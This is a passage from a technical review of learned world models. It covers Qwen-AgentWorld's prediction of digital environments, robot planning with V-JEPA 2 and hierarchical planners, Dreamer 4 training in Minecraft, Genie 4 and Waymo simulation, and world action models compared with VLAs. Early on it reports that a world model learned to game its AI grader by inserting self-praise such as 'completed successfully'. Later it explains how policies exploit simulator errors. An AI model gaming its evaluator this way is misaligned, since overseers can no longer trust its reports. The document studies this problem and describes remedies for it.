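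Predicting a terminal's output can take several steps of reasoning, and in one example the model worked through all of them. An agent requested data from a server on its own machine and passed the reply to a program that formats it. The software behind the server was missing, so the server had never started. The request therefore failed without a message, the formatter received nothing, and the screen showed a specific error.

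The team trained models of two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, in three stages:

- *Continued pretraining* taught the models to predict what environments return, using records of interactions along with material on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The project drew on more than 10 million interaction records in all. Training skipped most outputs that merely repeated the command, because they contain almost nothing to learn.
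- *Fine-tuning* on 7,094 selected examples taught the models to reason about the next state before predicting it.
- *Reinforcement learning* used about 92,000 interaction records. Another language model graded each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps, and these grades made up nine tenths of the reward. Programs that checked for exact correctness supplied the rest.

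During reinforcement learning, the world model learned to exploit errors in its grader by inserting praise for itself, such as a statement that an operation had "completed successfully". The team used the exact checks as one remedy. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had similarly exploited errors in its world model.

The team then compared the models' predictions with 2,170 outputs from real environments. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, against 54.7 for the same model without the special training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3. General-purpose language models can therefore already predict digital environments almost as well as a model trained for the purpose, which is evidence that they contain implicit world models of those environments. All the models did badly on search, where the best score was 37.8, because predicting a search engine's results requires knowing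 what is on the web.

The team used its world model in two ways. In the first, another model trains inside the world model, which serves as a *separate simulator*, through reinforcement learning. In the second, one *unified* model learns to predict the environment and then acts as the agent. The table gives some results, all for agents with 35 billion parameters tested in real environments or on standard agent benchmarks.

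| Use of the world model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of 4,000 everyday computer environments | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Simulator of tools, without special instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Simulator of tools, with special instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Simulator of web search, with invented facts | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Unified model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
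| Unified model | SWE-Bench Pro | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Unified model | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |

(The two Claw-Eval rows start from different versions of the agent.)

Simulation helped with Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work across 32 applications, only when the team gave the simulator a description of the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and instructions on which errors to introduce and which results to withhold. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information people and other models put into the description and instructions.

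The search result has a similar explanation. An agent that practised in the simulator scored 50.3, while one that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6 over the same early stretch of training. The team had set the simulator to show only part of the answer in its search results, so the agent learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4. The agent trained on live search often found what it needed in the summaries, and its count fell to 1.5. The simulator's advantage seems to have come more from harder practice than from accurate prediction. Developers could also make a real search engine harder by cutting its summaries short, but the experiment doesn't compare the simulator with that alternative.

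The team invented the facts in its simulated web, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search. This advantage would be hard to reproduce without a simulator.

The unified model's results are more direct evidence about prediction. Its extra training consisted only of predicting single outputs, without using tools, yet the model improved on all seven agent benchmarks the team tried. In one task, the agent had to make a mail server accept messages for a mailing list. The version without the extra training predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. The trained version predicted that the check came first, added the recipient to the right table and finished the task. Across Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share of the agent's explicit predictions that were correct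 rose from 69.9% to 78.3% with the extra training.

Part of this gain might come from extra training of any kind, because the agent wasn't compared with one that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also cites separate work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who added prediction of terminal output to an agent's ordinary training and roughly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Together, the results make it likely that digital agents gain from learning to predict. They don't particularly support LeCun's design, since the predictor is a language model that outputs text, and in the unified version it isn't a separate module.

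### Payments, messages and live servers

An agent that pays the wrong supplier, emails the wrong customer or crashes a live server can't undo the mistake just by restoring an old version, so failure rates that are acceptable when it works on a copy of a project are unacceptable here. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. If the simple curve above held at high success rates, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Fitted curves are not very reliable at their far ends, but this gives a rough idea of how much stricter the requirement is.

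The value of prediction depends on what a mistake costs. Let q be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and d the share of wrong actions that a prediction would catch. Predicting first is worthwhile if

q × d × L > the cost of predicting, including false alarms.

Suppose an agent issues refunds, one in 200 is wrong, and each wrong refund costs the shop £80. The expected loss is 40p per refund, so a prediction that catches half the mistakes saves an average of 20p and is worth buying at a penny or two. With the delivery bug, a mistake would have lost only ten seconds of computing time and required a quick undo, so it made more sense to run the tests than to predict their results.

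Software engineers have other ways to avoid permanent mistakes, and most don't involve a learned model. An agent can try a change on a copy of the server, have a program list what it would delete before deleting anything, or group database changes so it can cancel them together. An email system can hold a message for a minute, and a person can approve large payments. These measures restore some of the conditions that made the bug easy. Testing on a copy is less reliable when the copy differs from the original, for example when a test server has a hundred visitors and the live one has a million. An agent also can't use a copy to test how a customer will react to an email.

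That leaves a place for language world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives two of the reasons for building them as irreversible operations and private systems that developers can't practise on. But its experiments measure success on benchmark tasks, not how many permanent mistakes an agent avoids. An agent whose explicit predictions are right 78% of the time still gets more than one in five wrong. That may be accurate enough to flag a suspicious payment for a person to check, but it would be reckless to let the agent approve payments based on those predictions.

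### What "suffice" means

The evidence suggests that language-model agents can become good at digital work without developers first training a separate model of physical dynamics. Agents reached the time horizons without one. The failures in Epoch's tests also support this claim, because understanding physical dynamics would not have helped GPT-6 Astra notice its token limit.

The claim that language-model agents suffice for digital tasks is much weaker than the claim that agents need no world model. The agent that fixed the delivery charge predicted roughly what an edit would do before it ran anything, and the Qwen team's agents improved when they learned to predict more accurately. LeCun is right that acting well depends on anticipating consequences. For software, a language model can learn to do this from text and check most of its predictions by running the program.

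The boundary between digital and physical work is not always clear. An agent that designs a shelf bracket works entirely on a computer, but the bracket has to hold up a real shelf. The agent can calculate the stresses with an engineering program, which is an explicit world model that people wrote by hand. There might be no such program for judging from a video whether a stack of boxes in a warehouse will stay up, and nobody would have weighed the boxes. The agent would still only take in a file and write a sentence, but it would need to know how boxes fall.

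## How learned world models are used to plan, train and test

Developers use learned world models to choose a robot's next movement while it works, to train policies, and to test finished systems. The effect of an error in the model depends on how the model is used. If the error leads to a bad plan, the next camera image shows that something went wrong. A policy trained with the same error may keep acting on it after training, and a test that contains the error may pass an unsafe car.

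### Choosing one movement

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model used on a real robot. The researchers first trained an encoder on a million hours of video. They then froze it and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for what the operators were trying to do. The predictor had to produce the latent state of the next frame from a camera frame, the arm's position and a movement.

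To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the finished job, such as a cup in its new place. The robot then follows this procedure:

1. Encode the current camera image and the photograph as latent states.
2. Draw 800 candidate movements at random from a bell curve centred on no movement at all.
3. Run each candidate through the predictor to get the latent state it should lead to.
4. Score each candidate by ‖predicted state − goal state‖, the sum of the absolute differences, where lower is better.
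5. Fit a new bell curve to the best candidates and draw another 800. After ten rounds, take the centre of the curve as the movement.
6. Carry out the movement, take a new image and start again.

The researchers tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had trained further on the same collection of recordings. Both systems always succeeded at moving an empty gripper to a target. The other results, each from 20 attempts, were:

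| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better throughout, but the percentages are rough. The robot succeeded far more often at picking up a box than at grasping one, even though picking it up includes grasping it. With so few attempts, chance may explain part of this difference, but the grasping test was probably also harder in some way.

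### What replanning corrects

Suppose a robot has to push a block 10 cm, and its model overpredicts the distance of every push by 10%. A push predicted to move the block 2 cm moves it only 1.82 cm. If the robot plans five such pushes and carries them out without checking the block's position in between, the block travels 9.1 cm and stops about 0.9 cm short.

Now suppose the robot looks after each push and divides the remaining distance equally among the pushes it has left:

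| Push | Distance left before (cm) | Predicted move (cm) | Actual move (cm) | Distance left after (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 8.18 |
| 2 | 8.18 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 2.11 | 1.92 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 4.41 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.19 | 0.22 |

The model's accuracy has not changed, but the gap has shrunk from 0.9 cm to 0.2 cm, and a sixth push would reduce it to 0.02 cm.

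V-JEPA 2's predictor made a larger error of this kind. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the movement with the best score was about 5 cm. The arm still came within 4 cm of its target in every reaching test shown, probably because the system could plan again after the arm fell short.

Replanning can't help if the first push sends the block off the table. It also does little to correct encoder errors. If the encoder can't distinguish a cup 30 cm away from one 32 cm away, its encoding of every new image will contain the same error.

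Planning is also slow. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds on one graphics card to plan each movement, or nearly five minutes for the 18 movements of a pick-and-place. The researchers also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which took four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 was about 15 times faster. But V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting latent states is more efficient than generating video, although a fuller search might have improved Cosmos's success rate.

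### Why long plans fail

In that comparison, both planners looked only one movement ahead. This is enough for reaching, because each good movement makes the camera image look more like the goal photograph. Moving a cup from the left of a table to the right requires looking further ahead, because the arm must first go left to fetch the cup, which makes the image look less like the photograph. A planner that looks only one movement ahead will go right with an empty gripper.

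The researchers avoided this problem by supplying two extra photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The robot worked towards the first for four movements, the second for ten and the final goal for four. The 80% success rate for the cup therefore depended on people dividing the task into stages beforehand.

Looking further ahead can help, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options for each movement, 18 movements allow 10¹⁸ plans. Errors can also compound more over a longer chain of predictions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) measured the combined effect in Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. An ordinary planner succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75.

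This is worse than LeCun's formula for compounding errors would predict. If each stretch of 25 steps had an independent 84% chance of success, the overall success rate would fall to 71% at 50 steps and 59% at 75. An ordinary planner also has to search a larger space when there are more steps, so its success rate falls faster.

### Planning in stages

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second predictor that looks further ahead with each step. During training, a small network compresses each stretch of the arm's movements into a *macro-action* of four numbers, and the second predictor learns what state each macro-action leads to. If a macro-action stands for six movements, an 18-movement task takes three macro-actions. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible plans instead of 10¹⁸.

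The slower planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The state it predicts after the first macro-action becomes a temporary goal for the ordinary planner, which works out the movements. This predicted state replaces the photographs that people had to supply. Both planners start again after each new observation.

Given only one goal image, the ordinary V-JEPA 2 planner never completed a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm, while the two-level version succeeded 70% of the time with a cup and 60% with a box. The two-level version also raised the success rate for opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. Each pick-and-place figure comes from 50 trials, but these were ten arrangements repeated five times each, and repetitions mostly had the same outcome, so the evidence is closer to ten independent trials per object than to fifty. The strongest vision-language-action model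 in the comparison succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box, but it was given its goals in words, so the comparison is not exact.

In Push-T, the two-level planner succeeded in 89%, 78% and 61% of trials at distances of 25, 50 and 75 steps. If every 25 steps had an independent 89% chance of success, the rates at 50 and 75 steps would be 79% and 70%, which is close to the results. So most of the extra loss from searching longer plans disappeared, but longer tasks still failed more often.

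Both predictors in this system use the same latent space, so a distant goal has to specify as much detail as the next movement. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. In one simulated task, a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze. Its legs swing many times along the way, so a level that predicts far ahead can't predict their position and learns to leave it out. The higher levels keep the ant's location, which changes slowly.

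A single-level planner reached the goal in 18% of trials, while a three-level planner reached it in 73% and used less computation. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tested a planner that searched in short steps but scored the results in the highest level's latent space, and it succeeded in only 22% of trials. A three-level planner with one shared latent space did a little over half as well as the full system. Planning in stages and ignoring the ant's legs when choosing a route therefore both helped.

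Adding levels doesn't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a third made the planner perform badly in Push-T. Higher levels need long recordings, and the Push-T recordings were so short that a three-level model could use only 58% of the examples available to a single-level one. The higher levels also discarded little detail in the manipulation tasks, where everything changed at similar speeds. The benefit of extra levels for the ant may therefore not carry over to robots that handle objects such as cups. Zhang and colleagues used real robot recordings only to check plans against them, and did not run the plans on a robot.

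Hierarchical planning still requires a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard method starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these rounds with a network that proposes several sequences in one pass, then selects the best. This is partway to the fast policy that LeCun wants robots to learn from their plans.

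### Updating the model during use

Replanning corrects the robot's position but does not change the model, so the fifth prediction in the block example was still 10% too high. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) also uses each new observation to train the model. After every action, the system compares the predicted latent state with the observed one. It then uses the five most recent observations to make one small adjustment to the last layers of the encoder and the predictor, and plans again. If one adjustment removed the whole 10% error, the block would reach its target on the fifth push, but in practice it would usually remove only part of the error.

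In simulated block-pushing, updating the model nearly doubled the success rate for blocks with shapes it hadn't seen in training, and also helped with blurred or dark images. It helped much less when the researchers coloured the block or the target marker red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell them apart. In a maze where they changed the physics, the original model already did well, and may have inferred the change from the last three frames, which it received as input.

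AdaJEPA resets to the original model at the start of each task. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies updates that persist across tasks, which would suit a robot whose gripper has worn smooth. But persistent updates could also make later predictions worse. After handling one sticky cup, for example, the robot might predict that every cup will stick.

### How narrow the planning results are

All the real-robot successes described here come from an arm fixed to a table, moving one object or drawer. V-JEPA 2 required researchers to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The tests of updating during use were all done in simulation. If a robot needs a goal image, someone also has to produce it, so a person might have to clear and photograph the dinner table that LeCun wants a robot to clear.

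A physics engine could replace the learned predictor in many of these tasks. Given the objects' shapes, weights and friction, it can calculate where a pushed block will go, including when the block is hidden from the camera. Push-T and the ant maze are themselves physics programs, so in those tests the learned models approximate a simulator the researchers already had. Learning is more useful on a real table, where a model can work from a camera image without anyone measuring the objects. It can also learn effects that are hard to describe in equations, provided that the recordings include them.

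### Practising inside a model

A policy that learns from simulated practice does not need to plan before every movement. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent learned this way in 2018, and the Dreamer agents extend the method. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a Dreamer algorithm that was the first to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. It learned a world model from its own play and trained its policy on the model's predictions. It also kept playing the real game, for up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's usual speed. If a policy relies on an error in the model, it will fail in the real game, and the record of that failure can correct the model.

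A robot can't safely play for 58 days while it is still learning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set a harder challenge, which was to find diamonds using only recordings of other players. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had 2,541 hours of play to learn from. Training had three stages:

- The world model learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
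- The same network learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.
- The policy practised on sequences generated by the world model. Each began from a recorded moment, and reinforcement learning made actions with better-than-expected results more likely.

An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, but the generated sequences were much shorter. Dreamer 4 therefore also learned to estimate the rewards that would come after a sequence ended.

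In the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A fixed list of tasks guided it from one stage to the next, so it didn't have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe. A policy built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. That policy learned only by imitating players, but Dreamer 4's network also did better when it was trained by imitation alone. This suggests that learning to predict video helped even before the simulated practice began.

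The world model needed surprisingly few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. It improved 85% as much as a version given all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and just as much on another. A third version, given actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, still achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement in two other regions with very different scenery. If robots learn the same way, the scarcity of recorded actions may matter less than Dubois's comparison with internet text suggests.

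### How a policy exploits the model's mistakes

Policies tend to find flaws like the vanishing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation, because training favors whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the score is right. Suppose one strategy in a thousand gets a high score because of an error in the model. Trying 800 strategies at random gives a 55% chance of finding at least one of these, and trying 5,000 gives a 99% chance. More practice therefore makes exploitation more likely unless something corrects the model or restricts the policy.

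People completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulated game, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. However, the model has weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change when they shouldn't. A policy could in principle learn to face away from a rock wall for ten seconds and then turn back, because the model might redraw the wall with a diamond in it.

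Several parts of Dreamer 4's training make this less likely. The main one is a penalty for departing from the players' habits:

penalty = 0.3 × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)), summed over all actions a.

Here π(a) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a, and π₀(a) is the probability under the policy that only imitates players. Suppose there are two possible actions, and players chose one of them 30% of the time. If practice raises this to 90%, the penalty is about 0.24. If players chose it only 0.1% of the time, the penalty for reaching 90% is about 1.8, more than seven times as large. The policy would therefore need a large and consistent reward to make a habit of something players rarely do, such as facing away from a wall for ten seconds.

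The world model also isn't given the policy's task, so its predictions depend only on the policy's actions. Otherwise it might learn that players looking for diamonds usually find them, and generate diamonds whenever that was the task. For a similar reason, Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of play, leaving out the extra successful clips they used for imitation. A model trained mostly on successes would predict success too readily.

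These precautions have drawbacks. A policy that stays close to human play is unlikely to discover a good strategy that no player tried. The precautions also can't reveal an error in a situation that players often encounter, because the penalty is low there. Finding such an error requires a trial in the real environment.

*Minecraft* itself is a perfect place to practice, but Hafner and colleagues deliberately kept their agent from practicing there, to imitate the situation of a robot. Robot developers can use a physics engine, which runs fast, resets instantly and follows the same rules every time. But policies can exploit a physics engine's errors too, such as a gripper that holds a cup more firmly than real rubber would. Developers call the resulting loss of performance on real hardware the *sim-to-real gap*. A learned model can include whatever the recordings show, even if nobody has written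 equations for it. Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on robot videos, and people could then steer a simulated arm to flip a bowl or move a towel. They didn't train a real robot this way, so the demonstration shows only that the predictions looked right.

### Rehearsal in generated worlds

A *generative simulator* produces an interactive video or 3D scene that responds to actions. Google DeepMind's announcement *Genie 4* describes a model, released in October 2026, that generates worlds from a written description or an image. The user explores with a keyboard and mouse, and can type instructions to change the weather or add a character as the scene runs. Unlike a physics engine, the model doesn't require anyone to build the scene object by object.

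*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind puts the limit for continuous interaction at only around a minute. Either would be too short for a robot to rehearse clearing a dinner table. The company also warns that details and objects can change or drift, particularly in longer sessions, after several complicated instructions, or as the user moves around. If the robot turned towards the sink and back, a plate might be missing, and the rehearsal would no longer test whether the robot could clear the table.

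Genie 4 also depends on language models for much of its reasoning. According to Gangwar, when a user requests a complicated event, Gemini 3.8 Flash divides the request into smaller steps, monitors the generated scene and revises the steps if the user changes something. A sensible chain of cause and effect in a generated scene may therefore be partly the result of a language model's written plan. LeCun's opponents could reasonably cite this as an example of language models and world models working together.

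Google DeepMind has tried the same arrangement with robots. In its example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives each step as a caption while it generates a video of the robot. The company calls this an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but it gives no success rates and doesn't report that a real robot learned anything from it.

The captions are a more basic limitation. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" already states the outcome, so a generator that follows instructions well will show the cup rising. A robot developer needs to know whether a particular grip, at a particular angle and force, would hold the cup or drop it. Testing this requires a simulator that takes motor commands as input and can show the grip failing. The video could still help check whether the steps are in a sensible order, or provide varied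 training images.

### Simulated driving at Waymo

Driving is a more developed use of generative simulators. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to generate the camera images and lidar (laser distance) measurements that its cars would record. Engineers can control the car's movements, the road layout and other traffic, or describe a change in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed on that drive.

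Developers use world models partly to simulate events too rare to collect. If something happens once in every 50 million miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have encountered it about four times, which is too few for thorough testing. Waymo's examples of rare events include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. The company argues that a simulator trained only on its own drives could not produce such scenes well, whereas Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied set of videos.

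World models are also used to simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently, for example if it had driven on instead of giving way. Older methods reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and show it from a new position. Waymo says these reconstructions break down when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded parts of the scene. Waymo's model generates the missing parts.

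Those parts are guesses, however realistic they look, and so are the reactions of other drivers. No recording shows what the oncoming driver would have done if the Waymo car hadn't given way. Recordings of careful driving also contain few dangerous manoeuvres, so a model has the least evidence about some of the actions that matter most in a safety test. Longer scenes are harder to simulate because they require more computation and their quality is harder to keep stable. Waymo has built a more efficient version for these scenes, but didn't report in its announcement how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

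A conventional driving simulator is better at some of this work. It stores the position of every vehicle, so a lorry hidden behind a bus can't disappear from the simulation, and it can calculate braking distances from speed and grip. Engineers can repeat a test exactly after changing one line of the car's software. But they have to build each street and write rules for how pedestrians behave, and the images may look too artificial to test the car's vision properly. A learned world model adds realistic sensor data and a wider range of scenes and behaviour.

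How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on what engineers want to find out. Suppose a car would really crash in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a scenario, and the simulator wrongly shows a crash in 1 of every 100 other runs. In 10,000 runs, engineers would see about 10 genuine crashes and 100 false ones. They could review all 110 and might find a fault worth fixing. But if they used the simulated crash rate to estimate the real one, their estimate would be about eleven times too high. A simulator that wrongly removed obstacles would make the estimate too low, and reviewing the recorded crashes wouldn't reveal the missing ones.

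## Robot policies with and without prediction of the future

Most robots that learn from recordings act directly from a trained policy, whereas V-JEPA 2's arm searched through candidate movements in a model. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* sorts these policies by the network their developers start from. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network that learned to write text about images. A world action model starts from one that learned to generate video, and it usually predicts what the camera will see next along with commands for the robot. Developers of world action models report large gains over VLAs on unfamiliar tasks. It is less clear whether the gains come from predicting the future or from learning from video.

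### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Developers often use π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as the baseline in these comparisons. Like other VLAs, it has two main parts. The *backbone*, a pretrained vision-language model, takes in the camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster". An *action decoder* uses the backbone's internal activity to produce a short sequence of motor commands, called a *chunk*. Training on demonstrations adapts the network to the robot.

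RT-2's decoder picked its commands from a list of tokens, although a smooth turn of the wrist does not divide naturally into tokens. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains*, note that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, generates continuous movements by *flow matching*. Suppose a demonstrator turned the wrist by 10 degrees. Training mixes this number with a random one, say 2:

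mixture = t × 10 + (1 − t) × 2.

If t is 0.25, the mixture is 4. Given the mixture, t and the images, the network has to output the recorded number, 10, minus the random one, 2, which is 8. To act, the policy draws a random number and adds the network's output to it, so 2 becomes 10. Because the output is only an estimate, the policy takes several smaller steps and recomputes the output after each.

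A VLA can follow instructions that no demonstrator carried out. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The backbone recognizes her from its web training, and the demonstrations taught the robot to move objects. But a VLA will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data contained nothing similar. Ye and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on still images with text, which covers what things are but not how they move. Physical Intelligence addressed the problem by collecting demonstrations in many different places.

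### Generating the movement and the video together

DreamZero, a world action model from Ye and colleagues at Nvidia, is built on Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. It takes as input an instruction, the robot's joint positions and up to 6.6 seconds of past video. It then generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, at five frames per second, and the motor commands for that period, at 30 per second. Both start as random noise, which the network removes from them together by flow matching. After the robot carries out the commands, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors in the video do not accumulate from one prediction to the next.

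Ye and colleagues write the joint prediction as a product:

p(video, actions | history, instruction) = p(video | history, instruction) × p(actions | video, history).

The first factor predicts the video the camera should record as the robot carries out the instruction. The second, an *inverse dynamics model*, infers the commands that would produce that video. For example, if the gripper rises 5 cm between two frames, only certain joint movements could have raised it. One network learns both factors.

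The formula also shows that DreamZero is not an explicit world model. It can't predict the result of a candidate grip, because its video depends on the instruction and not on a proposed action. Liang and colleagues define a world action model more strictly, as one that estimates what a candidate action would do, and DreamZero doesn't fit that definition well. The robot follows the video as a plan, so if the video shows a cup rising in a grip that would really slip, the robot will use that grip. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures happened because the robot carried out a mistaken video. The advantage of this approach is that the policy doesn't need to search before the robot moves.

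### How little robot data there is

Every hour of robot demonstrations requires a robot and a person to steer it. Yi (2026), in Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that Nvidia pretrained GR00T 2, its November 2026 world action model, on 23,500 hours of such demonstrations, which would take one person working full time about 13 years to record. Nvidia also used 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore as they worked. Cosmos 3 had a similar imbalance between video and action data, with 348 million videos and 8 million action samples, according to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*.

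Video prediction makes the larger part of this data usable. A world action model's training loss has two terms:

L = error in the predicted video + error in the predicted actions.

A clip of someone stacking cups contains no motor commands, so it can train only the first term, which needs just the frames. An ordinary VLA has only the second term, so it can't use the clip unless developers add something, such as a written description or a guess at the commands. With the split, robot recordings also no longer need to show every task, only enough varied movement for the network to connect commands with their visible effects.

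Ye and colleagues tested this with nine tasks that DreamZero hadn't trained on. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing the tasks, without action labels, raised average task progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. Adding 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The gains are encouraging, but chance could account for them, since the standard errors of these averages are between 7.6 and 10.4 points and each gain is less than one and a half times its own standard error.

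Yi reports larger-scale evidence from GR00T 2, whose progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia trained it on more human video. On 50 tasks the target robot had never performed, GR00T 2 averaged 40% success without demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record. The first experiment compares amounts of video, so it supports the explanation of why video helps but does not show that a VLA would have done worse.

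Pretraining video may not need to show robots. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares two versions of a policy, one pretrained on web video and the other on video of remote-controlled robots. After fine-tuning, the web-video version missed its target positions by an average of 16.1 cm and the robot-video version by 16.0 cm, over 93 pairs of trials. Runway, a company known for video generators, concludes that the supply of general video is now the main constraint. The result suggests that web video is a good substitute for robot video, but an average miss of 16 cm, about twice the width of a mug, is too large for either version to place small objects reliably.

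Video also doesn't record force. A hand holding an egg and a hand holding a steel ball can look the same until the egg breaks. Ye and colleagues suggest that future world action models could predict touch and force as well as images, but sensors would have to record both, since internet video includes neither.

### DreamZero against VLAs

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with π0.5 and Nvidia's own earlier VLA, GR00T N1.6. They trained all three on the same 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices. The VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours from other robots, which gave them an advantage. In new surroundings with new objects, each policy then made 80 attempts at ten familiar tasks and 80 at ten unfamiliar ones, such as ironing and untying shoelaces.

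DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress on the familiar tasks, against 27.4% for the better VLA. On the unfamiliar tasks, it averaged 39.5% against 16.3%. The claim that it doubles the performance of VLAs is based on these figures, which measure partial progress, not completed tasks. Partial credit probably helped the VLAs, which often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

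Completion rates were lower in a second test, which gave each policy two attempts at each of 20 unfamiliar tasks on a single Franka arm. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), GR00T N1.6 in 5 (12.5%) and π0.5 in 3 (7.5%). DreamZero's lead of four successes over GR00T N1.6 could easily be luck, although it is consistent with the larger test.

The advantage shrank when the robot had plenty of demonstrations of the task itself. With 33 hours of demonstrations for folding shirts and 40 hours for clearing tables, DreamZero did about as well as the VLAs. It was clearly ahead only at packing fruit, which had 12 hours of demonstrations. This fits the idea that video makes up for missing robot data, though each result comes from only ten attempts.

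Ye and colleagues also built VLAs of DreamZero's size from vision-language models with no earlier robot training, and trained them on the same 500 hours of recordings. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the VLAs scored 0%, while DreamZero scored 50%. But VLAs do learn such tasks elsewhere, so their score may reflect unsuitable data. Ye and colleagues had chosen recordings with little repetition because they expected a world action model to benefit from variety. They also trained DreamZero on 500 hours of more repetitive recordings, which lowered its score to 33%, but didn't report how VLAs performed with that data.

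### Later systems

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese robot maker Robotera and several universities, built *Video Prediction Policy 2* (VPP2) on Wan, the video generator that DreamZero also uses. They argue that such generators are poor at following instructions for handling objects. When they gave the original Wan model 50 pictures of robots with instructions, only 4% of its videos showed the instruction carried out, as judged by an AI grader. They then trained it on clips that each covered one complete action, with a caption that named the hand or gripper, the object and the movement, which raised the figure to 90%. A version trained on fixed-length clips reached only 42%, probably because such clips often end before the captioned action has happened.

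On real ALOHA arms, with no training on the particular tasks, VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time across ten kinds of task, against 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for Fast-WAM. Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned both baselines on the ALOHA recordings in VPP2's training data. VPP2 and Fast-WAM are both world action models built on the same 14-billion-parameter video generator, but only VPP2 beat π0.5, which is a VLA, so starting from video is clearly not enough by itself to outperform a VLA.

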